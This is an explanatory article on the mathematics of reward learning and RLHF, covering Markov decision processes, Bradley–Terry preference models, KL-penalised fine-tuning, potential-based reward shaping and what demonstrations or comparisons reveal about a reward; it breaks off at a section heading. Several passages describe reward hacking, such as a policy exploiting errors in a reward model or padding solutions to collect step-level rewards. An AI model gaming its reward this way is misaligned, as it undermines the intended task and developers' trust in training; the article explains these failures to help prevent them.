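# Do formal guarantees about learning rewards in small, finite environments hold for large neural models?

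## Rewards, policies and learning from human judgements

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from evidence about their choices. It produces a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to whatever an artificial agent might do, so that a training algorithm can push the agent towards higher numbers. Engineers use it when they cannot write the rule themselves. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can give an example of one or say which of two attempts they prefer. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT.

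Reward learning also has a mathematical theory, much of it about environments small enough to write out in full. The theory includes exact results on what we can infer from human data and how far we can trust a learned reward. Whether those results carry over to neural networks with billions of parameters depends on a few premises, which are easier to state once the basic terms are defined.

### Markov decision processes

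The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability of moving to each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s, a, s′) for each transition from s to s′ by action a, and a discount rate γ. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023), a central work of the theory, defines MDPs this way, with finite sets of states and actions and γ strictly between 0 and 1.

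*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), uses the example of a thermostat that reads the temperature, switches a heater on or off, and earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. A simpler version has two states (cold and warm) and two actions (on and off). Suppose that "on" always leads to warm and "off" always leads to cold, that each step ending in warm earns 1 and each step ending in cold earns 0, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9.

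The return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

A heater that stays on forever has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. One that stays off has a return of 0, and one controlled by coin tosses averages 5. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. The Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action first and then following the policy. Under the always-on policy, both states have value 10, while switching off for one step and then returning to the policy gives a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The "advantage" of switching off is the difference, 9 − 10 = −1. Averaging a policy's value over the starting states gives a single number by which all policies can be ranked, and a policy with the highest number is optimal.

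This thermostat is an example of the tabular setting, where everything about the problem fits in a table. The reward has eight possible entries (two states, two actions, two next states) and the policy has four action probabilities. One can change the reward for one transition, or the behaviour in one state, without affecting the rest. A table can't list the states in Lambert's next example, a cart balancing a pole, because each state consists of a position, a velocity, an angle and an angular velocity, all continuous. The standard solution is function approximation, in which a neural network takes the state as input and computes the reward or the action probabilities from a shared set of parameters. Adjusting the output for one state then changes the output for others, including states that never appeared in the data.

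### Demonstrations and comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer from demonstrations which reward would explain a person's behaviour. This requires a model of how the person turns preferences into actions. One such model treats the person as optimal. A popular alternative is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its advantage, scaled by a parameter for how consistent the person is.

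With that parameter set to 1, a Boltzmann-rational person operating the small thermostat would choose "on" about 73 per cent of the time. An observer could work back from this frequency to the advantage gap of 1, but one who wrongly set the parameter to 2 would infer a gap of one half from the same behaviour. A perfectly optimal person would always choose "on" whether a warm room was worth 1 or 100, so the observer could not tell these values apart from the person's choices.

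The other main kind of data is comparisons. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and marked which they preferred. They could also call the two equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the pair was left out of the data.

To get from such votes to a reward, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between scores:

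P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting how often one player beats another from the gap between their ratings. For clips, r is the sum of rewards along the clip, and for text it is a score for the whole response.

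Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe a case from the PRISM dataset. A person asked two language models who the president of South Africa was. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other answered Cyril Ramaphosa, with a reminder that political offices change hands, and the person preferred this second answer. The comparison is evidence that the second response scores higher than the first, but not of how high either one scores, because adding the same constant to both scores leaves every probability in the formula unchanged.

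### The two stages of RLHF

RLHF applies this formula to a language model already fine-tuned on sample answers. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose 2022 recipe later work followed, was trained on roughly 10,000 sample answers, then 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

The first stage fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single score r(x, y). In the usual construction the engineers take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a small component that turns the network's internal summary of the text into one number. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that summary is a list of 4,096 numbers. If the summary were fixed, Liu and colleagues observe, the whole exercise would reduce to logistic regression on differences between summaries, a method that statisticians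 understand very well. In practice training adjusts the entire network, and the summary changes with it. For each comparison between a chosen response y_c and a rejected one y_r, training lowers the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

This loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 and about 2.13 when it trails by 2.

In the second stage the reward model stands in for the environment's reward, and the language model becomes the policy. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

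E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

where E is the average over prompts and over the responses that π produces. The second term is a penalty for departing from the reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The penalty was there when researchers first fitted reward models to people's judgements of text, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and the reason for it is practical. A reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that moves far enough from its starting point can find responses that score well because the estimate is wrong.

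If the policy can take any form, this problem has an exact solution, in which π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, and their scores differ by 1. The best policy then favours the higher-scoring response 73 per cent of the time at β = 1, and more than 99.99 per cent of the time at β = 0.1. A small error in the reward model that has little effect at a high β can therefore determine which response the policy gives at a low β.

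RLHF is now only one part of a language model's training after pretraining. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from the three steps of 2022 to recipes in which developers train many specialist models and merge them into one. Much of the reinforcement learning now uses a checker instead of a reward model, such as a program that tests whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers still use learned rewards, though. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning "on human and synthetic reward signals", and Lambert still gives RLHF the main role in training for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

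### Text generation as a decision process

The theory uses states and actions, but a language model produces text, so applying the theory requires deciding what counts as a state. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on training algorithms, describes the two conventions for doing so.

In the response-level version, the prompt is the state, the complete response is a single action that receives one reward, and the episode ends there. The model's actions do not affect which prompt comes next. Statisticians call this a contextual bandit.

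In the token-level version, each token (a word or a piece of one) is an action, and the state is the prompt plus all the text so far. The transitions are deterministic because the next state is the current state with the new token added at the end. This removes a usual difficulty of reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that there is no need to explore how the environment responds to actions when the response is known in advance.

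In practice, RLHF mixes the bandit and token-level views. The reward model scores the finished response at its last token, while the penalty for departing from the reference policy accrues token by token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, call it a contradiction that engineers learn the reward as if for a bandit and then optimise it one token at a time. Unlike the textbook setting, RLHF nearly always uses a discount factor of γ = 1, because the score belongs to the whole response and there is no good reason for early tokens to count less than late ones. Skalse and colleagues work with infinite trajectories and γ below 1, so even a theorem that otherwise suits text may need some adjustment before it applies. Lambert expects discounting to matter again as models take real sequences of actions, such as running code or browsing the web. The token-level view also becomes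 less simple there, because the model's own tokens don't determine what a web page returns.

### What the tabular theorems take for granted

Skalse and colleagues describe their setting as idealised and say that their results concern the limit of infinite data. Five premises recur across the tabular literature, though not every theorem needs all of them.

- States and actions are finite, and few enough for each combination to have its own entry in a table.
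- The judge sees everything that bears on the reward. A person who compares two trajectories has seen both of them in full.
- Data are unlimited and cover every relevant option, so that the learner knows the exact probability of each choice and not an estimate from a sample.
- The model of human choice is correct. If the mathematics has people comparing options by the Bradley–Terry formula, then they really do.
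- The policy can take any form. Whatever table of action probabilities would be best, training can reach it.

A language model technically satisfies the first premise, because its vocabulary is finite and its responses have a maximum length. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, and no dataset will contain more than a tiny fraction of them. The mathematics of finite sets still applies, but it is impossible to give every possible response its own data and its own parameter, so the third and fifth premises fail.

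A theorem's conclusion can still hold when one of its premises does not. If a proof shows that two different rewards would generate exactly the same data, however much is collected, then a finite sample cannot distinguish them either. But a guarantee that learning ends up at a good reward given unlimited data may not hold for a finite sample. Function approximation can occasionally help, since the ambiguity disappears if the network cannot represent one of the two rewards, though whether it then learns the right one depends on luck or good design. Each later section therefore covers which premise a given proof uses and what happens to the result without it.

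### Whether the theory is worth having

Joar Skalse argued for this kind of work in a February 2025 essay, *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*. Skalse wants quantitative safety claims that rest on assumptions anyone can inspect, and doubts that experiments alone can supply them for very powerful systems. Skalse thinks formal learning theory can, through proofs that a method converges or bounds on how much true reward is lost when the learned reward is somewhat inaccurate. Skalse ambitiously suggests that, with more attention, a "mathematical theory of outer alignment" (of how to specify what we want from an AI system) might take one to three years, but concedes that the theory offers little help in determining whether a trained system adopts the goal it was given.

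Skalse gives two replies to the objection that language models have made reinforcement learning outdated. The first is that imitation and prompting stay close to what people already know how to do. A chess program trained on human games may become slightly better than the players it learned from, but inventing new strategies takes something like reward maximisation, so Skalse predicts that reward will become important again. This has partly come true. Lambert and Timbers describe large-scale reinforcement learning as the centrepiece of DeepSeek's R1 model, released a month before Skalse's essay. But R1's reward came mainly from checking answers rather than from a model of human preferences, so a theory of reward learning is less applicable to it.

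The second reply, which is more relevant to whether the theorems transfer, is that "reinforcement learning" names both a family of algorithms and a type of problem. The theory is about the problem, which includes any sequential decision, whatever procedure produced the decision-maker. Skalse compares this to game theory, which explains a good deal about conflicts even when the parties have never tried to compute an equilibrium.

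Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give a reason to doubt that this is enough. "Real-world LLMs are far from tabular", they write, because a model has far fewer parameters than there are pairs of prompt and response, so it cannot represent most conceivable policies. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its derivation assumes that the policy can take any form. Even with a finite set of responses and unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, they construct a case with three responses in which DPO leaves the policy worse than it started.

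That example does not refute Skalse, whose claim was not about one training method. It does show a limit of the distinction between problem and algorithm, because the set of policies a network can represent is a property of the network and stays the same whichever algorithm trains it. A theorem about the optimal policy holds for a table of any length, but the network may be unable to represent that policy.

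## When two reward functions lead to the same behaviour

Doubling every entry in a reward table doesn't change what an agent should do. Reward functions can also differ in less obvious ways and still lead to the same behaviour. A learned reward function that differs from the right one only in these ways does no harm. Whether this is still true for neural networks depends on what "the same behaviour" means.

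Two rewards are equivalent in the weaker sense if they make the same policies optimal. They are equivalent in the stronger sense if they also rank all the other policies in the same order by expected return. The difference matters when a network cannot represent any optimal policy, because it can then only learn a suboptimal one, and rewards with the same optimal policies may rank the suboptimal ones differently.

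Suppose an agent makes a single choice among three actions, whose true rewards are 3, 2 and 0. A learned reward gives them 3, 0 and 2. The first action is best under both, so an agent that is free to choose it loses nothing by following the learned reward. If the agent's network cannot represent the first action, the second is best under the true reward, but training on the learned reward leads to the third, which earns a true reward of 0 instead of 2. A milder limit also causes a loss. If the network can give the first action a probability of at most one half, the best policy splits its choices equally between the first two actions and averages a true reward of 2.5. Training on the learned reward splits them equally between the first and the third, which averages 1.5.

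In RLHF, the KL penalty causes this problem even when the policy can take any form. With β = 1 and a reference policy that chooses each action equally often, the exact solution chooses the first action about 71 per cent of the time under either reward. Under the true reward, it chooses the second action 26 per cent of the time and the third less than 4 per cent, and the learned reward swaps these two figures.

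### Potential shaping

The best-known way to change a reward without changing the ranking comes from attempts to speed up training. An agent that earns a reward only at a distant goal may wander for a long time before earning anything, so designers often add a bonus for progress. This practice, called reward shaping, is easy to get wrong. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and the agent drove in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on the theorem that followed, reduces the problem to a few states in which every step has a reward of −1 and each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then give a net reward of 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat this forever.

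Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the bonus and found a form that is always safe. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then add this to the reward for every transition from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters to the reward and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, so each step back subtracts 3, and a round trip still reduces the total reward by 2, as it did without the bonus. The theorem is that potential shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the original reward and the transition probabilities.

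The proof needs only addition. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_T the discounted sum of the shaping terms is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every intermediate potential appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, and with the same discount both times. These terms cancel (the sum "telescopes"), which leaves only the two ends:

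G′ = G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Here G is the original return and G′ is the shaped one. If the trajectory never ends, the term for the last state shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the trajectory ends, the designer can remove that term by setting the final potential to zero. That leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state, and the agent has no influence over that state.

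For example, let γ be 0.9 and let an agent choose between two routes. The short route takes one step and gives a reward of 5. The long route takes two steps. The first leads to a middle state and gives no reward, and the second gives a reward of 6. Let Φ be 2 at the start, 10 in the middle state and 0 at the end.

| Route | Rewards | Return | Shaped rewards | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
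| Short | 5 | 5 | 5 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = 3 | 3 |
| Long | 0, then 6 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, then 6 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −4 | 7 + 0.9 × (−4) = 3.4 |

The individual rewards look completely different, and the last step of the long route now carries a penalty, but that route's return is still 0.4 higher than the other's.

The cancellation happens on every trajectory, whichever policy produced it. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's expected return by the same constant, the average potential of the starting states. This preserves the ranking of policies and the differences in expected return between them, so a policy that is 0.4 below the best before shaping is still 0.4 below it afterwards.

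Shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, however the agent represents its policy. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same when some policies are unavailable or when a neural network replaces a table. A KL penalty doesn't change this, because it depends on the policy and not on the reward. Doubling the reward also preserves the ranking by return, but with a KL penalty it has the same effect as halving β. For a language model, the starting state is the prompt, so the shaping terms add up to an offset that depends on the prompt.

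### Whether anything else is safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, apart from potential shaping and rescaling, "any other transformation may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the environment.

A change to the reward that isn't potential shaping may alter the optimal policy, but it doesn't always. In the two-route example, potential shaping would keep the gap between the routes at 0.4. Adding 0.1 to the reward for the short route narrows the gap, but the long route stays ahead by 5.4 to 5.1. A designer who didn't know the size of the later reward couldn't count on that. If it were 5.6 instead of 6, the long route would be worth 5.04, and the same bonus would make the short route better. The converse is therefore about what a designer can safely do without knowing the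 details of the environment. When the environment is known, more transformations are safe, and Skalse and colleagues characterise the full set that preserves the optimal policies of a given task.

The original proof of the converse assumed that, for all the designer knows, any state could lead to any other. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) showed that a much weaker condition is enough. Whenever a state has two possible successors, the agent must be able to choose between them by taking different actions in some environment consistent with what the designer knows. A designer who knows that a robot moves on a grid and cannot teleport, but does not know where the walls are, still has no safe additive bonus other than potential shaping.

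In text generation the transitions are completely known, but with γ = 1 a bonus is still safe for every possible task reward only if it adds up to the same total for all responses to a prompt. If the totals for two responses differ by 1, the true reward could score the response with the smaller bonus one half higher than the other, and score all remaining responses far lower. Adding the bonus would then make the other response optimal. Any bonus with a constant total is potential shaping, where the potential of a partial response is the bonus collected so far minus the total.

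*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a bonus outside this family. The method uses the agent's estimates of how good each action is for the task, and corrects the bonus only where it would change which actions are best. This doesn't contradict the converse, because the method uses knowledge of the task. But it preserves only the optimal policies. The total bonus can depend on what the agent does, so the order of the other policies can change. The guarantee may therefore be of no use to a network that cannot represent an optimal policy.

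### Endings, histories and changing potentials

The most common way to lose the guarantee is to mishandle the end of an episode. If the short route led to its own end state, with a potential of 1 instead of 0, its shaped return would be 5 + 0.9 − 2 = 3.9, which is higher than the long route's 3.4. Giving every end state the same potential can also fail if the episodes differ in length and γ is below 1. With a potential of 5 at both end states, the final potential would add 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the short route's return and 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 to the long route's, so the short route would have the higher shaped return, 7.5 compared with 7.45.

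The standard remedy is to set the potential to zero at the last step of every episode. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) credit this to a 2017 paper by Grześ. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, add that this includes episodes cut off by a time limit. A language model's response that reaches its maximum length therefore needs the same treatment as one that finishes properly. When the potential is a trained network, training does not ensure that it is zero at the end, so the engineer has to set it to zero there, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of bonuses that change during training.

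The proof works for any potential, not just a function of the current state, as long as the reward adds a number when the agent reaches each point of the trajectory and subtracts the same number when it leaves. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues apply this to bonuses for novelty and surprise, which can depend on everything the agent has seen in training. Such bonuses help an agent explore, but they can also keep it watching a screen of random images, because the images never become predictable. Their method adds the bonus to the reward during the episode and subtracts the accumulated sum at the end. It requires that the bonus at each step not depend on the agent's later actions.

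For the same reason, shaping works when the agent sees only part of its environment. A potential computed from the observations so far telescopes like any other. In text generation the state already contains the whole history, so any fixed function of the prompt and the partial response can serve as the potential.

A potential that changes during training is safe under the same condition on arrivals and departures. If the software uses a potential of 10 when the agent reaches the middle state but, after an update, uses 12 when it leaves, the shaped return of the long route falls from 3.4 to 1.6, below the 3 of the short route. Bahrpeyma warns of this in systems that store old experience and later recompute only one of the two terms. Recomputing both with the current potential avoids the mismatch, but the reward then changes slightly after each update.

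### The same objective, learned differently

Two rewards that rank every policy identically can still produce different training runs.

Most training of language models by reinforcement learning uses policy gradients, which sample behaviour and then make each action more or less likely in proportion to the return that followed. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) proved in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that shaping leaves the expected update unchanged but can increase its variance. Shaping lowers the return from a state s by Φ(s) whichever action the agent takes there. This constant averages out because raising the probability of one action lowers the probabilities of the others.

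In the two-route example, suppose the probability of taking the long route is a logistic function of a single parameter, and the agent currently takes each route half the time. A sampled long trip then raises the parameter by half its return, and a short trip lowers it by half its return. Without shaping, the updates are +2.7 and −2.5, which average +0.1. With a starting potential of 2, they are +1.7 and −1.5, which have the same average but vary less. With a starting potential of −2, they are +3.7 and −3.5, which have the same average but vary more. With a starting potential of 5.2, both updates are exactly +0.1.

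A potential close to the true value of each state acts as a baseline, a quantity engineers subtract from returns to reduce noise, while a poor potential adds noise. The result about expected updates holds for neural networks as well as tables. But training uses a limited number of samples, so added noise can slow learning or change the final policy.

Q-learning has an even closer equivalence, though it carries over less readily to other settings. The algorithm keeps an estimate of the Q-value for every state and action. After each step, it moves one estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners. One receives shaping rewards and starts with, for example, a table of zeros. The other receives no shaping rewards and starts with a table set to Φ(s)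 for every action in state s.

When both learners take the first step of the long route, the shaped learner receives 7 but predicted 0, so its error is 7. The other receives nothing but moves from a state it values at 2 to one it values at 10, so its error is 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. Wiewiora proved by induction that, given the same experience, the errors also match at every later step. The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Any rule that chooses actions by the differences between their values, as nearly all the usual rules do, will behave identically for both learners.

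This argument assumes that the values are stored in a table. A network might be unable to represent its original starting values plus Φ. Even if it can, it needs different weights to do so, and the effect of an update depends on the current weights. The same error of 7 would then change the two networks' estimates for other states in different ways. Adding Φ to the network's output as a fixed term would restore the match, but this is no longer a choice of starting weights. Wiewiora left continuous states for future research, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks.

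The equivalence also suggests that shaping speeds up tabular learning mainly by providing better starting values. In *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion about agents that usually take the action they currently rate highest and sometimes act at random. In the tabular case, their measure of how well such an agent explores depends on the reward only through the returns of policies, so shaping cannot improve it. They attribute the gains seen in practice to optimistic or pessimistic starting values.

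An agent's initial Q-values can greatly affect how well it learns. Müller and Kudenko trained agents on a 25-by-25 grid using the true value of each state as the potential, which should be the best guidance. When all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agents had not converged after 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 gave fast but unstable progress, and starting at 0.01 fixed the instability. It is hard to set a neural network's initial outputs this precisely, so Müller and Kudenko instead add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. In theory this does not change the objective, but it can improve learning, including with neural networks on standard control tasks.

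A method with a correct guarantee can even learn worse than one without it. Forbes, Wang and colleagues tested three earlier methods that correct novelty bonuses so that the optimal policies stay the same. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are very rare, none of the three did better than the uncorrected bonus.

### Step-by-step rewards for language models

The closest thing to shaping in language-model training is the process reward model, which scores each step of a solution as well as or instead of the final answer. Suppose that γ is 1, a correct answer gets a reward of 1, and the process reward model gives every plausible step a score of 0.8. If the trainer simply adds these scores to the reward, five plausible steps add 4 and ten add 8, whether or not the answer is right. The language model can then increase its reward by padding its solutions, as the bicycle agent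 did by riding in circles.

The safe alternative is to treat the score as the potential of the partial solution and reward only changes in it. A step that raises the score from 0.5 to 0.8 gets a reward of 0.3, and the final step gets the value of the answer minus the last potential. If the trainer leaves out that last subtraction, each solution keeps its final score, and a convincing wrong answer can do well. The potential difference must also use the same discount as the return. If the return uses γ = 1 but the shaping term mistakenly uses 0.99, a solution that passes through 100 intermediate states with a potential of 0.8 loses 0.8 in total, almost as much as the reward for a correct answer.

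DeepSeek trained R1 without a process reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this surprising, and reports the developers' explanation that checkable answers already provide enough signal and that step-level scores can be exploited. R1's reward included a bonus for correct formatting, weighted at 0.1. This bonus isn't potential shaping, because its total depends on the response. It can therefore reverse the ranking of two policies, although its small weight limits such reversals. For example, if the accuracy and formatting rewards are each either 0 or 1, a policy with perfect formatting and 50 per cent accuracy scores 0.6, while one that never formats correctly but has 55 per cent accuracy scores 0.55.

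Potential shaping has no effect in the usual version of GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO as sampling a group of responses to each prompt, subtracting the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the usual version, every token in a response then gets the resulting number as its advantage. Shaping lowers the total reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount, and subtracting the mean removes that amount.

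GRPO does distinguish between steps, but indirectly. When several responses in a group begin with the same tokens, their updates to those tokens add up, so the update to a shared opening depends on the average result of the responses that contain it. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, this is equivalent to training with a process reward model estimated from the group, and finds that shared openings are common in realistic conditions. It also finds that GRPO handles steps badly when some occur much more often than others in the group, which can hinder both exploration and exploitation. On a synthetic task, a correction made training more robust to this imbalance. Because the implicit step scores come entirely from the outcomes, they don't change how policies rank by outcome reward, but training can still go wrong.

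Explicit step rewards matter in variants of GRPO that credit each token with the rewards that come after it. Gupta and colleagues' result implies that potential shaping would have no effect on average in these variants either, but the result holds only for plain policy gradients and fails under several common implementation details.

If the algorithm normalises individual step rewards before adding them up, a solution's total depends partly on its number of steps. Suppose one correct solution has a single step with reward 1, and another has three steps with rewards 0, 0 and 1. Both total 1, so normalising the totals would treat them equally. But the four step rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so normalising them first gives the short solution a total of +1 and the long one −1.

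Reward shaping can also change which updates GRPO clips. GRPO stops pushing a token's probability up or down once it has moved far enough in the direction of the token's advantage, and shaping can turn that advantage from positive to negative.

Some methods spread the final score over the tokens of a response instead of adding a bonus. Bahrpeyma classifies this as redistribution, not shaping, because the total for each response stays the same. The ranking of policies therefore doesn't change, but the updates are biased if the share given to an early token depends on later tokens. The rewards that follow a later token then no longer capture all of its effects. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues had to rule out this dependence on later actions.

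Finally, dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of each prompt's updates depend on the potential. With a KL penalty, this amounts to using a different β for different prompts. Without a KL penalty, the scaling would change only the speed of learning in a tabular policy. In a neural network, prompts share parameters, so the scaling also affects which prompts' updates dominate when they conflict.

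## What demonstrations and comparisons reveal in a finite environment

Even with unlimited data, a learner can infer the wrong reward if it would have produced the same data as the true one. This does no harm if both rewards lead to the same behaviour. So to judge whether a kind of data is good enough, we need to know which changes to a reward leave the data the same, and whether any of them would change what the trained agent does.

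Skalse and colleagues built a general method on this comparison. They treat a source of data as a function f. Its input is a reward, and its output is everything a learner could find out from unlimited data of that kind, such as the exact probability of each action in each state. Rewards with the same output form a class. The data can lead the learner to the right class but not to a particular reward within it. The intended use of the reward is another function g, whose output might be the set of optimal policies, and it divides rewards into classes of its own. The data are sufficient if every data class fits inside one use class. In symbols, for any two rewards R₁ and R₂,

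f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In the earlier choice among three actions, the true rewards (3, 2 and 0) and the learned rewards (3, 0 and 2) both make the first action best. The two sets of rewards are therefore in the same data class if the demonstrator always takes the best action, and in the same use class if the aim is to compute the optimal policy. If the agent's network cannot represent the first action, they are in different use classes, and the demonstrations are not sufficient.

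If two rewards give the same Q-values, they also agree on anything computed from those Q-values, including the behaviour that most models of human choice predict. Data generated this way therefore cannot distinguish the two rewards, so a single proof about Q-values covers many kinds of data.

### What each kind of data leaves open

The table below gives the main results of Skalse and colleagues for a finite MDP. A fragment is any stretch of a trajectory, even a single step, while a whole trajectory runs from a starting state to its end. In a noisy comparison, the probability of preferring one option follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with returns as the scores. In a noiseless comparison, the judge always prefers the higher return. Redistribution means changing the rewards for different next states without changing their average.

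| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? | Enough to rank all policies there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state | Yes | No |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy | Potential shaping; redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Changes to impossible transitions | Yes | Yes |
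| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state; changes to unreachable transitions | Yes | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling; changes to impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero | Not always | Not always |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least positive scaling and everything that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave open; the full list is unknown | Not always | Not always |

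The last column follows from the list of changes. Potential shaping preserves the ranking of policies, and so does redistribution, because it doesn't change expected returns.

### Learning from demonstrations

Demonstrations by a perfectly optimal person are less informative than almost any other data in the table. We can construct another reward that fits them by choosing any value for each state, giving the best actions the reward that produces those values, and giving all other actions any lower reward. If we choose a value of 0 for both of the thermostat's states, switching on has a reward of 0, and switching off might have a reward of -0.01 in a cold room and -1,000 in a warm one, or the other way round. The observer learns that switching off is a mistake but not how serious it is.

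Demonstrations reveal even this much only if the person sometimes takes each action that is tied for best. If the person might never take some of them, a reward of zero everywhere would explain any behaviour, because it would make every action optimal.

A Boltzmann-rational person's behavior reveals much more, because they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. As in the earlier thermostat example, an observer who knows the consistency parameter can calculate the gap between two actions' advantages from how often the person takes each action. The best action always has an advantage of 0, so the observer can work out all the other advantages. The observer still can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping and redistribution, because neither changes any advantage.

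The maximum-entropy model explains the same randomness differently. It treats the person as maximising the return plus λ times the entropy of their choices, which measures how unpredictable the choices are. The ambiguity turns out to be the same. For rewards that depend only on the state and the action, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give an exact formula:

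r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here π is the observed policy, E is the average over next states, and v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward that fits the behaviour, and v is that reward's value function, including the entropy bonus. With n states and k actions, the reward has n × k entries, but the policy has only n × (k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state, matching the value of v in each state.

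Suppose that λ is 1 and that someone switches the thermostat's heater on 73 per cent of the time, whether the room is cold or warm. They may like switching it on and get a reward of 1 each time, or they may like warm rooms and get a reward of 1.11 for every step that begins in one, whatever they do in that step. Both preferences lead to identical choices because, with γ at 0.9, a warm room at the next step is worth 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 now. In the formula, v is the same in both states if the person likes the switch, and 1.11 higher in the warm state if they like warmth.

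Economists encountered this problem independently when inferring, for example, what workers value from the job offers they accept. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that a standard economic model, in which random shocks to preferences replace the entropy bonus, predicts exactly the same behaviour. The classical remedy in economics (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) is to assume that we know the reward for one "anchor" action in every state. If we know that switching off always earns 0, the formula has only one solution for v, and switching on must earn 1. This rules out the explanation that the person likes warmth, because that would give a reward of 1.11 for switching off in a warm room. But the data cannot show whether the anchor is right, and if the person really does like warmth, the method still gives a single answer, which is wrong.

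### Why a judge's mistakes are informative

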